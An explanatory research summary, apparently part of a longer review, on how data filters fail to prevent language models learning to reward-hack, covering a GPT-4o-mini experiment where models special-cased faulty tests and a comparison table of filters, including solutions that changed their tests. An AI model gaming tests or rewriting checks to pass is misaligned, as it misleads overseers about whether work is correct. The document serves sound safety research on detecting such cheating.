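A model can learn to cheat more even when a filter removes every dishonest solution from its training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post by Ariana Azarbal, describes an experiment with programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. Azarbal's team told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant writing in special cases, and it cheated in this way 28 percent of the time. The team then trained the same model on only the honest solutions, leaving out the instruction. Afterward, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

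The filter checked the final programs, but the training examples also included the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Azarbal's team thinks training reinforced this focus on the tests. Subliminal learning may have contributed, but it cannot fully explain the result, because the same data made other models cheat more than ordinary training did.

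The experiment used only 146 training examples and one type of task. The post does not report the obvious check, which is to train on the programs without the reasoning. Azarbal's team does not think this effect is why leading models cheat today.

### Missed cases and unmeasured properties

Some of these filters made mistakes about the property they measured. Others measured it correctly, and the trouble came from a different property.

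| Filter | What it measured | What got past it | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues' format check | Whether a list contained only numbers | A preference for an animal | Unmeasured property |
| O'Brien and colleagues' document filter | The subject of each document | The ability to use facts in the prompt | Unmeasured property |
| Azarbal's honesty filter | Whether the final program cheated | Reasoning about how to pass tests | Unmeasured property |
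| Ward and colleagues' monitor | Whether an attempt cheated | Two kinds of cheating | Missed cases |
| Khalifa and colleagues' first filter | Whether a solution passed its test | Solutions that changed the test | Depends on the description |

The last row could be classified in two ways. The filter made no mistakes in checking whether solutions passed, so honesty could count as a property it did not measure. But its users cared about whether solutions were correct, and as a check on that it missed about one case in 80. Ward and colleagues' monitor is similarly hard to classify, because it made no errors in detecting the one kind of cheating it covered.

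The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Developers can find missed cases by checking a sample of the accepted material with a slower, more reliable method. Khalifa and colleagues could identify the cases their first filter had missed exactly, and when they removed them, the cheating did not develop. A more accurate filter would not have helped Azarbal's team, because theirs had no known errors left to fix.

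To detect an unmeasured property, developers have to examine the trained model, preferably alongside a control. Cloud and colleagues could recognise the student model's preference for owls because they could compare it with a second student, whose teacher had no favourite animal, and because they knew to ask about animals. A developer with no such suspicion would have to compare the two students on a wide range of questions, and might still not ask one that revealed the difference.
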